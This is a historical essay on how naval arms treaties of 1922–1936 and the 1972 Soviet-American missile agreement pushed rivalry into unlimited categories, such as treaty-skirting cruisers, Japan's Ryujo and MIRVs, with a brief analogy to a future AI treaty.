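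Historians have often treated the Ranger as a warning against building carriers too small, noting that it was the only prewar American carrier that never fought in the Pacific. Alvey thinks they have taken the ship's wartime duties as proof that it was unfit. The Wasp was no faster or better protected, and it did fight there. In 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, ordered that the Ranger be ready for emergency combat, although it was then training pilots. The admirals do seem to have valued the ship more than its later reputation suggests. But the navy stopped asking for carriers of that size as soon as it had the choice, which is better evidence of what it thought of the design.

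### Carriers too small to count

A navy with tonnage to spare probably had little interest in the exemption for carriers of 10,000 tons or less. The General Board considered converting 10,000-ton cruisers into light carriers in 1925 but rejected the idea.

Japan had more reason to be interested. Even if it had counted the Akagi and the Kaga at only 27,000 tons each, they would have used 54,000 of its 81,000 tons. It planned the Ryujo to carry 24 aircraft and weigh 8,000 tons, which kept the ship outside the quota. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the navy then decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be useful and added a second hangar above the first, without making the hull longer or wider. The second hangar doubled the ship's capacity to 48 aircraft, of which 37 could be operational. The ship was top-heavy and too lightly built, and after a year in service the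 navy had to remove two of its main guns, add ballast and fit larger bulges along the sides.

Navypedia, an online reference work on warships, puts the carrier Ryujo's real weight near 10,000 tons, well above the 8,000 that Japan declared. As with Japan's heavy cruisers, other powers had no right to check the declared weight. Japan had planned to keep the Ryujo outside its carrier quota, but the London treaty of 1930 brought small carriers into the quota before the ship was finished.

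The Ryujo is a clear case of a limit leading a country to build what the limit didn't cover, and the ship's size and purpose are hard to explain any other way. But Japan was avoiding the limit on carriers. The ship therefore provides no evidence about whether the battleship limit moved rivalry into carriers, except that Japan wanted more carriers than the treaty allowed.

### Did the treaty produce carrier aviation?

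The best-known argument that the treaty helped comes from John Kuehn, a former naval aviator who teaches military history at the US Army Command and General Staff College. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), an interview about his book of the same name, he rejects the older view that the treaty was uniformly bad for naval design. He gives most weight to Article XIX, which barred the United States from building or strengthening bases on most Pacific islands. American plans for a war with Japan required the fleet to cross the ocean, fight from island to island, retake the Philippines and then cut off Japan's trade. Without bases, the fleet would have to bring its own aircraft, repair facilities and supplies.

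Kuehn traces this pressure through the work of the General Board. In 1922 the board wrote a statement of naval policy based explicitly on the treaty, and the navy circulated the statement throughout the fleet. The board modernized old battleships under the treaty's rebuilding rules, promoted floating dry docks that could travel with the fleet, and studied a "flying-deck cruiser", a cross between a cruiser and a carrier that the navy never built. Kuehn also disputes the popular story that battleship admirals held back the airmen. He found the two groups' views surprisingly alike, and thinks the navy as an institution valued air power throughout the period.

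Unlike Bull, Kuehn mainly argues that the treaty's limit on bases, more than its limit on battleships, made the navy look for other ways to do what bases did, and that carriers were only one of them. A navy with 525,000 tons of battleships still needed air cover and repairs on the far side of the Pacific.

Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's book *Agents of Innovation*, says that Kuehn proves "hands down" that a treaty freezing battleships made the US Navy stronger by 1941. That seems too generous. The documents show that officers planned around the treaty, as any competent staff would have, but not that they would have neglected carriers without it. Kuehn himself also argues, in a podcast interview summarized in Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019), that a shortage of resources created the need to innovate. Congress would probably have kept the navy short of money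 in the 1920s with or without the treaty.

Carrier work had begun before the treaty. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* records that Congress authorized the Langley's conversion in 1919. That summer, the General Board declared that aircraft had become "an essential arm of the fleet". Britain had a carrier with a full-length flight deck in service by the end of the First World War. Japan was building one, the Hosho, before the Washington conference met.

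Admiral William Sims had maintained that no number of carriers could attack a foreign country without the support of a superior battleship force. According to Naval Aviation News, war games at the Naval War College in 1921 persuaded him that the battleship had a short future, and by 1925 he was calling the fast carrier "the capital ship of the future". Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that the college's games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the navy's shift from battleships to carriers.

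*American and British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919–1941*, a 1999 history by Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles, makes the fuller case against a treaty explanation. Its entry in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* lists the innovations it covers as aircraft designed specially for carriers, radar, logistics and war games. The treaty regulated none of these. An earlier article, *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987), treated arms treaties and reduced spending together, as postwar conditions that the American, British and Japanese navies all had to cope with.

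Britain and the United States had the same carrier quota and the same right to convert two large hulls, and Britain began with more experience. Yet the Americans had overtaken the British in carrier aviation by the Second World War. Because both navies were under the same treaty limits, those limits alone cannot explain the difference. One likely reason is that the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the period, while the US Navy controlled its own. The U.S. Naval Institute essay on the interwar treaties, which relies on Kuehn, says that the Washington Treaty reinforced the conservatism of British admirals, while treaty and budget limits together made American admirals more inventive. If that is right, navies can learn very different lessons from the same limits.

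Better aircraft would have changed carriers under any treaty. According to Navypedia, the Ryujo carried 5 fighters and 12 torpedo bombers, all biplanes, in December 1933, and in August 1942 it carried 22 Zero fighters and 6 modern torpedo bombers.

The American exercises are harder to separate from the treaty. In 1929 the navy set the Lexington and the Saratoga against each other in its annual exercise, Fleet Problem IX, which made a profound impression on tacticians, according to *Carrier Evolution VI*. In Fleet Problem X the next year, the navy treated a carrier with its cruisers and destroyers as a complete, high-speed striking force. The navy learned to use carriers independently from these exercises, which depended on two very large, fast ships that it had only because of the conversion clause. It would have learned much less with only the Langley, a slow ship that it regarded as an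 experiment. The best argument that the treaty advanced American carrier aviation is probably that it gave the navy these ships several years before Congress would have bought anything comparable.

The treaty did not start a rush to build carriers. The table combines figures from MacDonald and Johnston. Its tonnage excludes the Langley because, according to MacDonald, the navy considered the ship experimental and did not count it against its quota.

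| End of year | American carriers | Tonnage, without the Langley | Share of the 135,000-ton quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1930 | 3 | 66,000 | 49% |
| 1936 | 4 | 80,500 | 60% |
| 1941 | 7 | 154,600 | No limit in force |

When the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the United States had three carriers under construction, but those in service had used only three-fifths of its allowance. The navy should have reached the carrier limit much sooner if money saved on battleships had gone into carriers. The treaty process also delayed the Ranger, because President Herbert Hoover suspended work on it in early 1930 until the London treaty was ratified. Italy was allowed 60,000 tons but completed no carriers, and France completed only one. Britain had six by 1930 and still had six in 1936. Japan went from one in 1922 to three in 1930 and four in 1936. Among these navies, only Japan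 designed a carrier to escape the quota.

The American carrier fleet grew faster after the limits ended. In May 1938 Congress authorized another 40,000 tons of carriers, which became the Hornet and the Essex. By then American shipyards were building battleships again, and the navy built more of both as war approached in Europe and the Pacific. If the battleship limit had been what pushed American effort into carriers, lifting it should have drawn some of that effort back to battleships.

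## The London treaties and the smaller gaps they left, 1930–1936

The five Washington powers met again in London on 21 January 1930 and tried to limit every important class of warship. The Geneva conference had failed to close the gaps left in 1922, but the Wall Street crash of October 1929 gave governments a new reason to agree. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, they wanted to spend less, and naval limits looked like the easiest way to do it.

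### Quotas for every major class

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers into heavy cruisers, which had guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, which did not. The table shows the maximum tonnage each navy could have in service on 31 December 1936, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
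|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, ships | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four classes, tons | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The cruiser quotas settled the quarrel of 1927. The Americans got more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones, and both totals were well below the 400,000 tons that Admiral Jones had been willing to accept at Geneva. Britain gave up its demand for 70 cruisers and later planned to have 47 at the end of 1936, according to a telegram in the U.S. State Department records.

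The heavy cruiser quotas matched what Britain and Japan already had or were building. Britain's 13 County-class and two York-class ships used its full quota of 146,800 tons, and Japan's twelve used its full 108,400. Only the United States could still add heavy cruisers, and it had to give up five of the 23 that Congress had authorized.

The negotiators also tried to close the loopholes in the quotas that they could foresee. They banned submarines of more than 2,000 tons, with a few exceptions, and let each navy put only 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage into ships of more than 1,500 tons. Small aircraft carriers now counted against the carrier quota. A navy could fit landing decks to no more than a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, which limited the hybrid ships that the American General Board was studying. The powers also extended the battleship building holiday to the end of 1936, and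 the three largest navies agreed to give up nine more capital ships, though they could keep three of them, partly disarmed, for training.

France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept its quotas for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Italy offered to accept any limit as long as France accepted the same one, but France refused to grant Italy equality. Hall calls the Italian offer brilliant politics because it made France look like the obstacle to disarmament.

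### Where building went next

A light cruiser could still weigh up to 10,000 tons, and the treaty limited the size of its guns but not their number. Japan had used up its heavy cruiser quota, so it gave its next large cruisers, the Mogami class, fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. The United States followed with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns. Fifteen such guns, with shells of roughly 100 pounds each, fired about 1,500 pounds at once, compared with 2,500 pounds for the ten 8-inch guns of an earlier Japanese heavy cruiser. But the smaller guns could fire faster, which made up for some or all of the difference.

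After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the fifteen main guns on each Mogami-class cruiser with ten 8-inch guns. This is good evidence that its navy had wanted heavy cruisers from the start and had built the closest thing the treaty allowed.

These ships still escaped the limits less than the heavy cruisers of the 1920s had, because every large light cruiser used up part of a fixed total. The American quota of 143,500 tons would have covered 14 ships of 10,000 tons or 27 of about 5,200. Britain, which cared more about the number of ships, chose smaller ones. The State Department telegram lists eight of the Leander class at about 7,000 tons each and three of the Arethusa class at about 5,200.

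The treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their speed or weapons. Japan used this exemption to build small torpedo boats that carried much of the armament of a destroyer. This put too much weight too high in a small hull, and one of the boats, the Tomozuru, capsized in heavy seas in March 1934. Most of its crew died. The navy then checked its other new ships and had to alter many of them, including the carrier Ryujo.

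The treaty did not oblige Japan to overload its torpedo boats, and a more modest design would have been safe. But a boat that could do little more than patrol a harbour would not have made up for a shortage of destroyers. The exemption also could not have changed the balance between the navies much, because twenty boats of 600 tons would have totalled 12,000 tons, about a ninth of Japan's destroyer quota.

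Japan also planned its building around the treaty's expiry date. The quotas applied to ships completed by the end of 1936, and Hall records that Japan's 1931 and 1934 programmes included many ships due for completion in 1937. Japan aimed to build as many ships as possible while appearing to comply.

Some effort may have gone into areas that no naval treaty limited. Hall points out that a battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, which he thinks was true of no other fifteen-year peacetime period in the previous century. The important advances were in aviation, radar and anti-submarine methods. He suggests that navies may have given more attention to radar and sonar because they could not compete in ship size. This is possible, but he offers no budget figures to support it, and air forces had good reasons to develop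 radar without a naval treaty.

### A clause for threats from outside

Britain accepted limits on its cruisers, destroyers and submarines, while France and Italy, two nearby naval powers, had no quotas and could build as many as they liked. Article 21, later known as the escalator clause, was meant to make this tolerable. A party that believed new building by an outside power affected its security could exceed its quota after telling the other parties by how much and why. The others could then make a proportionate increase in the same class of ship.

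For years Britain did not use the clause, although France and Italy were building steadily and the French submarine force had grown larger than the British one. According to Hall, the government feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan. The clause had a weakness, because a British increase in response to France would have entitled Japan to build more as well, which could have created a threat in Asia.

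Britain finally invoked it on 15 July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap by the end of the year. A minister's answer in Hansard (1936) gives the number of ships as 37, all more than 12 years old. The United States then announced, "very reluctantly", that it would do the same, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936).

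Britain had exceeded its destroyer quota by 27 per cent, so Japan's share of the increase came to about 28,000 tons. Japan wanted to take more than half of this in submarines. *Old Naval Vessels*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, puts its plan at about 15,600 tons of submarines and 11,100 tons of destroyers. The treaty allowed a matching increase only in the class that Britain had named, so the Americans insisted that Japan invoke the clause separately for its submarines. Japan agreed, citing the needs of national defence.

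The American reply shows that the clause required little. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the State Department did not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines. It asked only that Japan use the proper procedure. As a result, the three navies kept about 107,000 tons of old ships between them, but the quotas were due to expire within months.

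### Japan turns against the treaties

The 1930 treaty had already caused a political crisis in Japan. Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, had declared in 1922, when Japan accepted its battleship ratio, that "war with America starts today!" For the London conference he demanded 70 per cent of American strength in the smaller classes of warship, above all heavy cruisers.

The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, worked out a compromise that gave Japan nearly the 70 per cent it wanted. Across the four classes combined, Japan was allowed 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage. Its quota in heavy cruisers was only 60 per cent, but the United States agreed to delay its last three ships. Until the first of those was completed, in 1936 at the earliest, Japan would have 108,400 tons to the Americans' 150,000, or 72 per cent. Once all three were built, Japan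 would be 17,600 tons short of 70 per cent, which is less than two ships.

Katō still objected that the compromise threatened Japan's safety and honour. The Prime Minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, answered that refusing it would bring an arms race that Japan could not win. The American building programme supported his argument. Congress had authorized 23 heavy cruisers, so without a treaty Japan's twelve would have been about 52 per cent of the American number, unless Japan built more. Hamaguchi won the argument only after the emperor, Hirohito, told him to make every effort to reach an agreement.

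Ratification led to a second fight. Hall says the government had to promise the navy more money in return for accepting the treaty. The limits agreed at London on some ships therefore helped the navy get funding to build others, much as the 1972 agreements came with assurances of further weapons work.

Hamaguchi won approval for the treaty, but six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Katō's supporters gradually forced pro-treaty officers out of influential posts. Control of the navy passed from civilian ministers to the naval command, and by 1932 Hamaguchi's party had lost power. Japan had by then invaded Manchuria, and it later left the League of Nations.

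In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the Washington Treaty. At the second London conference, which opened a year later, Japanese delegates demanded a "common upper limit", meaning equality with Britain and the United States, and walked out on 15 January 1936 when this was refused. The U.S. Naval Institute essay records that the walkout caused little alarm. The *Washington Post* found "no cause for excitement", and the *Los Angeles Times* declared, "So now for a naval race!"

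Japan used its freedom to build the Yamato class, battleships of about 66,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty maximum. In May 1936 it had denied rumours about a giant battleship. Hall says the first keel was laid around the end of 1934, which would make the ship a serious breach of the treaties. The usual date of November 1937, ten months after the limits ended, is more likely to be right.

The Yamato class is also evidence that the limits had moved some Japanese effort into cruisers in the 1920s. Japanese officers had described heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships, and once the navy could build battleships again, it ordered the largest in the world. But Japan was much richer in the late 1930s than in 1922, and its government was much more willing to borrow for weapons, so the navy might not have built such ships earlier even without the limits.

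### What the 1936 treaty still limited

Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty in March 1936. According to Hall, only the American government had seriously considered further cuts, when Roosevelt proposed reducing fleets by a fifth. The treaty contained no quotas, so each navy could build as many ships as it wanted. But NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that it still limited the size of the ships and their guns:

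- Battleships could weigh up to 35,000 tons. Their guns could be no larger than 14 inches, but this rose to 16 inches if any Washington power refused to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused.
- Aircraft carriers could weigh up to 23,000 tons, down from 27,000.
- Nobody could begin a heavy cruiser before 1943, or a light cruiser of more than 8,000 tons.
- Submarines stayed at 2,000 tons.

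Several of these rules closed gaps that navies had already used. The 8,000-ton limit ruled out more cruisers like the Mogami and the Brooklyn, though any party could suspend it if another country's cruiser building threatened its security. A ban on battleships of less than 17,500 tons prevented copies of Germany's "pocket battleships". Germany had built these under the Treaty of Versailles's 10,000-ton limit, with bigger guns than the Washington Treaty allowed on a cruiser. The 600-ton exemption also ended, so navies would have had to declare a boat like the Tomozuru.

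To prevent surprises, each government also had to announce its building programme every year and give the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. Germany and the Soviet Union accepted similar terms in 1937, with concessions on cruisers, and Italy joined in December 1938. Hall concludes that the treaty had no effect on what its members built, since it permitted whatever they wanted to do.

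Japan's absence soon undermined even the limits on size. A party could exceed them if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them, but this depended on knowing about the ship. In March 1938 the United States wanted to be free of the battleship limits but saw a serious objection to using this clause. The State Department told its embassy that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that an outside power had begun such a ship. Japan had by then been building the Yamato for four months, by the usual dating of its start.

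### Did the quotas drive Japan out?

If the 1930 quotas drove Japan out, then closing the gaps in a treaty by making it broader could also drive a member out, including in a treaty on AI.

The timing gives this explanation some support. During the 1920s Japan could make up for its smaller battle fleet with cruisers and submarines, and it did so, according to Pen and Sword's summary of its book *Warships After London*. In 1930 Japan lost much of that freedom, and its politics turned against the treaties almost at once, a year before it invaded Manchuria. Hall thinks the London ratios "completed the damage begun at Washington".

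But Katō Kanji had been angry since 1922, when the treaty covered only battleships and carriers, and he had pressed for 70 per cent or withdrawal at Geneva in 1927. A narrower treaty would still have left Japan with the ratio he resented most. It would not have improved Japan's position in cruisers either, as Hamaguchi saw, because the Americans could have outbuilt Japan. The London treaty gave Katō's faction a public defeat to campaign against, which was probably its main contribution to the collapse.

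The other explanation is that Japan's aims in Asia made any limit untenable. Hall observes that the powers reached agreement in 1922 and 1930 only because they had no serious conflicts with each other and faced no immediate threat from outside. After 1931 Japan was in conflict with China and had alarmed both Western powers, which made another agreement on the old terms very unlikely.

The treaties did little to hinder Japanese expansion. The ban on new Pacific bases kept the American and British fleets at a distance, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the bargain of 1922 gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Hall says that Japan pursued its conquests for a decade "secure behind her Treaty navy". A government that cared only about expansion in China had a reason to keep the limits, because they restrained the one navy that could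 outbuild its own.

Japan might still have left the treaty system if it thought the Americans would not bother to outbuild it. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) gives this explanation. In 1922 Japan's leaders accepted an inferior ratio because they were sure they would lose a race. By the 1930s the Depression had turned Americans inward, and Japanese admirals argued that American wealth would not matter without the will to spend it. This accounts for the timing better than expansion alone does, and explains why Hamaguchi's warning about an arms race stopped persuading people. Resentment made the admirals want to leave, and they acted once they had defeated their opponents at home and thought that leaving would do Japan little harm.

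Hall attributes the breakdown of the treaty system partly to its failure to cover every navy and every kind of weapon. The events of 1930 to 1936 do not fit this explanation well. France and Italy, which had no quotas for smaller ships, made Britain less secure, but Britain stayed in the system. Japan left because it objected to its ratio in the classes that the treaty did cover.

### Did restraint leave Britain and the United States behind?

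Samuel Eliot Morison, the American admiral and naval historian, argued after the Second World War that the US Navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed a naval treaty. He blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless.

The United States fell behind Japan in some classes because Congress had not paid for the ships that the quotas allowed. Hall says that while the London quotas applied, Japan had more cruisers than the United States, and more submarines than either the United States or Britain. Yet the quotas allowed the Americans 323,500 tons of cruisers to Japan's 208,850. For the first four years of the treaty, Britain and the United States kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines at about their 1930 level, well under their limits. The American carrier force was also far below its quota in 1936.

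British destroyers show the same problem. Under the treaty allowance, Britain expected to have 117 destroyers at the end of 1936, 43 of them more than 12 years old. The treaty permitted new ships to replace those that had passed their age limit, but Britain had spent too little on replacements and so filled part of its quota with old ships.

The treaties may still have encouraged this neglect, because governments kept expecting further cuts, as they had in the 1920s. Hall also thinks that without a treaty the two navies might have started rearming from a higher level. But he doubts the difference would have been large, since the governments of Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the British Prime Minister from 1929, were unlikely to spend much on warships anyway. Morison's complaint about the islands has a similar weakness. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State who negotiated the Washington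 Treaty, gave up the right to fortify them partly because he expected Congress to refuse the money.

American rearmament began before the limits ended. In 1933 Roosevelt ordered nearly a quarter of a billion dollars of naval building, and a year later Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. Maurer and Maurer describe his policy after 1936 as one of restraint, meant to tempt Japan back into negotiations. That is consistent with the earlier building if Roosevelt was willing to build up to the old limits but not far beyond them until the late 1930s. Any time lost after 1936 was his choice, because the 1936 treaty did not limit how many ships he could build.

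When the Americans expanded their navy, they ordered a fleet that Japan could not match. Maurer and Maurer argue that this made Japan's early lead self-defeating, and also dangerous, because Japan's leaders decided to attack in 1941 before the new American ships were ready.

Hall also suggests that the limit Britain and Germany agreed on for the German navy in 1935 may have strengthened Britain. It set a maximum size for that navy, so the British knew roughly what they might face at sea. Without the agreement, he thinks, Britain might have spent some of its 1936–39 air rearmament money on battleships, which would have been of little use in 1940. He doesn't show that any minister made this choice.

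## Multiple warheads on a frozen number of missiles

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, just as the London treaty of 1930 had limited the size of a light cruiser's guns but not their number. Both superpowers then added warheads by using MIRVs, which let one missile carry several. This is the best-known nuclear example of rivalry moving into what a treaty doesn't limit.

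### How one missile attacks several targets

An ordinary missile releases its warhead when its engines stop, and the warhead falls towards the target without power. A missile with MIRVs releases a small powered platform, often called a bus. The bus sets its speed and direction, drops one warhead, adjusts course, and drops the next. The targets can be separate cities or missile silos, as long as they lie within the area the bus can cover. An earlier device, the multiple re-entry vehicle, only scattered several warheads around a single target.

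Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, but each side could watch the other's flight tests and see the warheads separate. This made timing important, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a study based on American negotiating records. Each side could verify a ban on MIRV tests from a distance. Once a country had finished testing, only inspectors at the silos could tell what it had deployed, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

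The United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles and an average of about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles in submarines, for a total of about 6,600 warheads. Its other 664 missiles could still attack one target each. The force of 1,710 missiles could therefore attack about 7,270 targets, up from 1,710, without any new launchers.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

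Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. The table shows what happens if one country strikes first.

| | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Three per missile, one aimed at each silo | 334 | 800 | 1,998 | 600 |
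| Three per missile, two aimed at each silo | 667 | 960 | 999 | 120 |

With single warheads, the attacker uses its whole force and the victim still has 200 missiles. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker destroys the same 800 silos with a third of its force. If it aims two warheads at each silo, only 4 per cent survive, and the attacker ends with about eight times as many warheads as the victim. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, called a silo-based missile with MIRVs a "good killer, but not a good survivor". The extra warheads make the missile more dangerous to the other side and also a better target, since one warhead can now destroy three.

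These sums exaggerate the danger because they leave out submarines. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reports that the United States kept 60 to 65 per cent of its missile submarines at sea. Even at the lower figure, a Soviet attack on every American silo would have left nearly 3,000 Poseidon warheads out of reach. The Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its submarines at sea, so it depended more on its silos and had more to fear from accurate American warheads. According to a summary in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, *MIRV* (1976), a formerly classified American history of the programme, held that the American warheads contributed to the arms race to the extent that Soviet leaders thought they improved the American ability to strike first.

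American officials saw that the Soviet Union might one day use multiple warheads against them too. In June 1969 a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, considered what would happen if the Soviet Union put eight warheads on each of 400 large SS-9 missiles. That would give it 3,200 warheads, about three for every Minuteman silo. Safeguard, with a few hundred interceptors, could do little against so many. The memorandum concluded that "a MIRV ban looks good".

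### The attempt to ban MIRVs

President Lyndon Johnson had authorized the MIRV programme in January 1965. Two years later, State Department officials proposed a ban on testing new kinds of strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, insisted that any such ban would need inspectors. By mid-1968 Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to accept a ban, but they did not say so, to avoid a fight with the Chiefs.

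The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Within days the Soviet Union led an invasion of Czechoslovakia, which ended hopes of starting arms talks that autumn. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the American position, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

By June 1969, five months after Nixon took office, the United States had tested Minuteman missiles with MIRVs seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next year. Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on testing. Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went further, proposing that both countries "stop where we are" on launchers, MIRVs and missile defences together. He warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Bull said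 much the same about cruisers two years later. Nixon would not let Smith put the plan to the Soviets, and neither delegation raised MIRVs at the exploratory talks in Helsinki that November.

In April 1970 each side made an offer that the other was bound to refuse.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
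| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The United States had nearly finished testing its MIRVs, and the Soviet Union had tested none. The American proposal would have banned further tests, so the Soviet Union could never have developed a reliable MIRV, while the United States could have kept making and storing them. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers test until they caught up, and nobody could have verified its ban on production. Kieninger believes that Kissinger demanded inspectors to make sure the Soviets said no. The American offer would also placate Congress, since the Senate had just voted 72 to 6 for an immediate halt to new deployments.

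Nixon's outside advisers on arms control, led by John McCloy, told him that American intelligence could verify a ban on MIRVs without inspectors. McCloy complained that the official proposal led towards an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition". The United States completed its MIRV tests that summer. After that, a ban on testing alone would have preserved the American lead, so the Soviets had no reason to accept one. The first American MIRVs are usually dated to 1970, though Kieninger puts them in 1971 or 1972. The negotiators left MIRVs out of the agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972.

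Kieninger calls this a mistake and thinks Nixon's first months in office offered a rare chance to stop MIRVs. He admits nobody knows whether the Soviets would have agreed. They had avoided talks in 1967 while building missiles to catch up, and their own proposal in 1970 protected their right to test. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, later described the refusal to ban MIRVs as the key decision of the talks and one that harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviets. Michael Krepon quotes Hyland in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). If there was a real chance, it probably came in 1968 or early 1969, before either country had tested MIRVs enough to trust them.

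### The Soviet Union catches up

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the Interim Agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage". His deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the American missiles allowed under the agreement would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to give up MIRV tests on land-based missiles while the Interim Agreement lasted, although the United States would keep the MIRVs it already had. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Brezhnev refused, and the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974.

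In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed in outline that each country could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, with MIRVs on no more than 1,320 missiles. The United States planned to put MIRVs on only 1,046, so the limit would not have cut its programme. Kissinger told reporters afterwards that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970.

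Krepon doesn't believe him, and argues that everyone involved knew more warheads would endanger missiles in silos and speed up the arms race. Kieninger's documents support Krepon. In June 1969, Kissinger received the memorandum about the SS-9, and the CIA found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. Kissinger saw the CIA's finding as a "massive problem" for his effort to prevent a ban. He may have underestimated how quickly the Soviets would catch up, but he could not have been surprised that they tried. By 1983 he was calling for multiple warheads to be eliminated, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

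Pentagon estimates that Norris and Cochran reproduce show how far the Soviet Union had closed the gap by the end of the decade. The estimates include bombs and missiles carried by aircraft.

| Start of year | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Norris and Cochran think both countries had more warheads than this, partly because the Pentagon published only unclassified estimates. But the estimates clearly show that the American total had levelled off, as one would expect if the planned MIRV programme was complete, while the Soviet total was rising by about 1,000 a year.

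Kieninger says the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. If it began in 1974 with about 1,600 single warheads and kept up that pace, it would have had about 7,000 on land by 1985. Some American intelligence projections for the mid-1980s had been as high as 14,000.

### Why MIRVs outlived their official purpose

American officials usually justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which in the early 1960s they had expected to be enormous. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation at SALT, recalled a forecast of 2,000 long-range interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By the mid-1970s, he wrote, the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100. He added that the Soviets had dropped some planned defences because they would not work against MIRVs. His account appears in a reply printed with *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?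 (II)*, an article by Albert Wohlstetter that disputes the idea of an arms race.

If so, the programme had partly achieved its purpose before the ABM Treaty. The intelligence behind it had also changed. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, in another reply to Wohlstetter, point out that McNamara told Congress in 1967 and 1968 that the United States had to plan for missile defences around major Soviet cities. Within about a year, almost all American analysts agreed that the Tallinn system, one of the two Soviet systems that had worried them, could not stop missiles. The other system protected only Moscow.

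The ABM Treaty then left the Soviet Union with 200 interceptors at most. If the United States had put one warhead on each of its 1,710 missiles, about 1,500 would have got through even if every interceptor had worked perfectly. If a Soviet attack had left only the submarines at sea, about 390 of the 656 submarine missiles would have survived, and about 190 warheads would have got through in retaliation. MIRVs made retaliation more certain, but the United States could have caused terrible damage without them.

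David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, even wanted the Soviet Union to keep some of its missile defence. In July 1970 he wrote to Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets had a system around their capital. If the Pentagon had wanted MIRVs mainly to defeat missile defences, a complete ban on those defences should have been more attractive. The Pentagon did have one reasonable objection to such a ban. It doubted that American intelligence could detect every Soviet violation, and MIRVs would be insurance against a defence built in secret.

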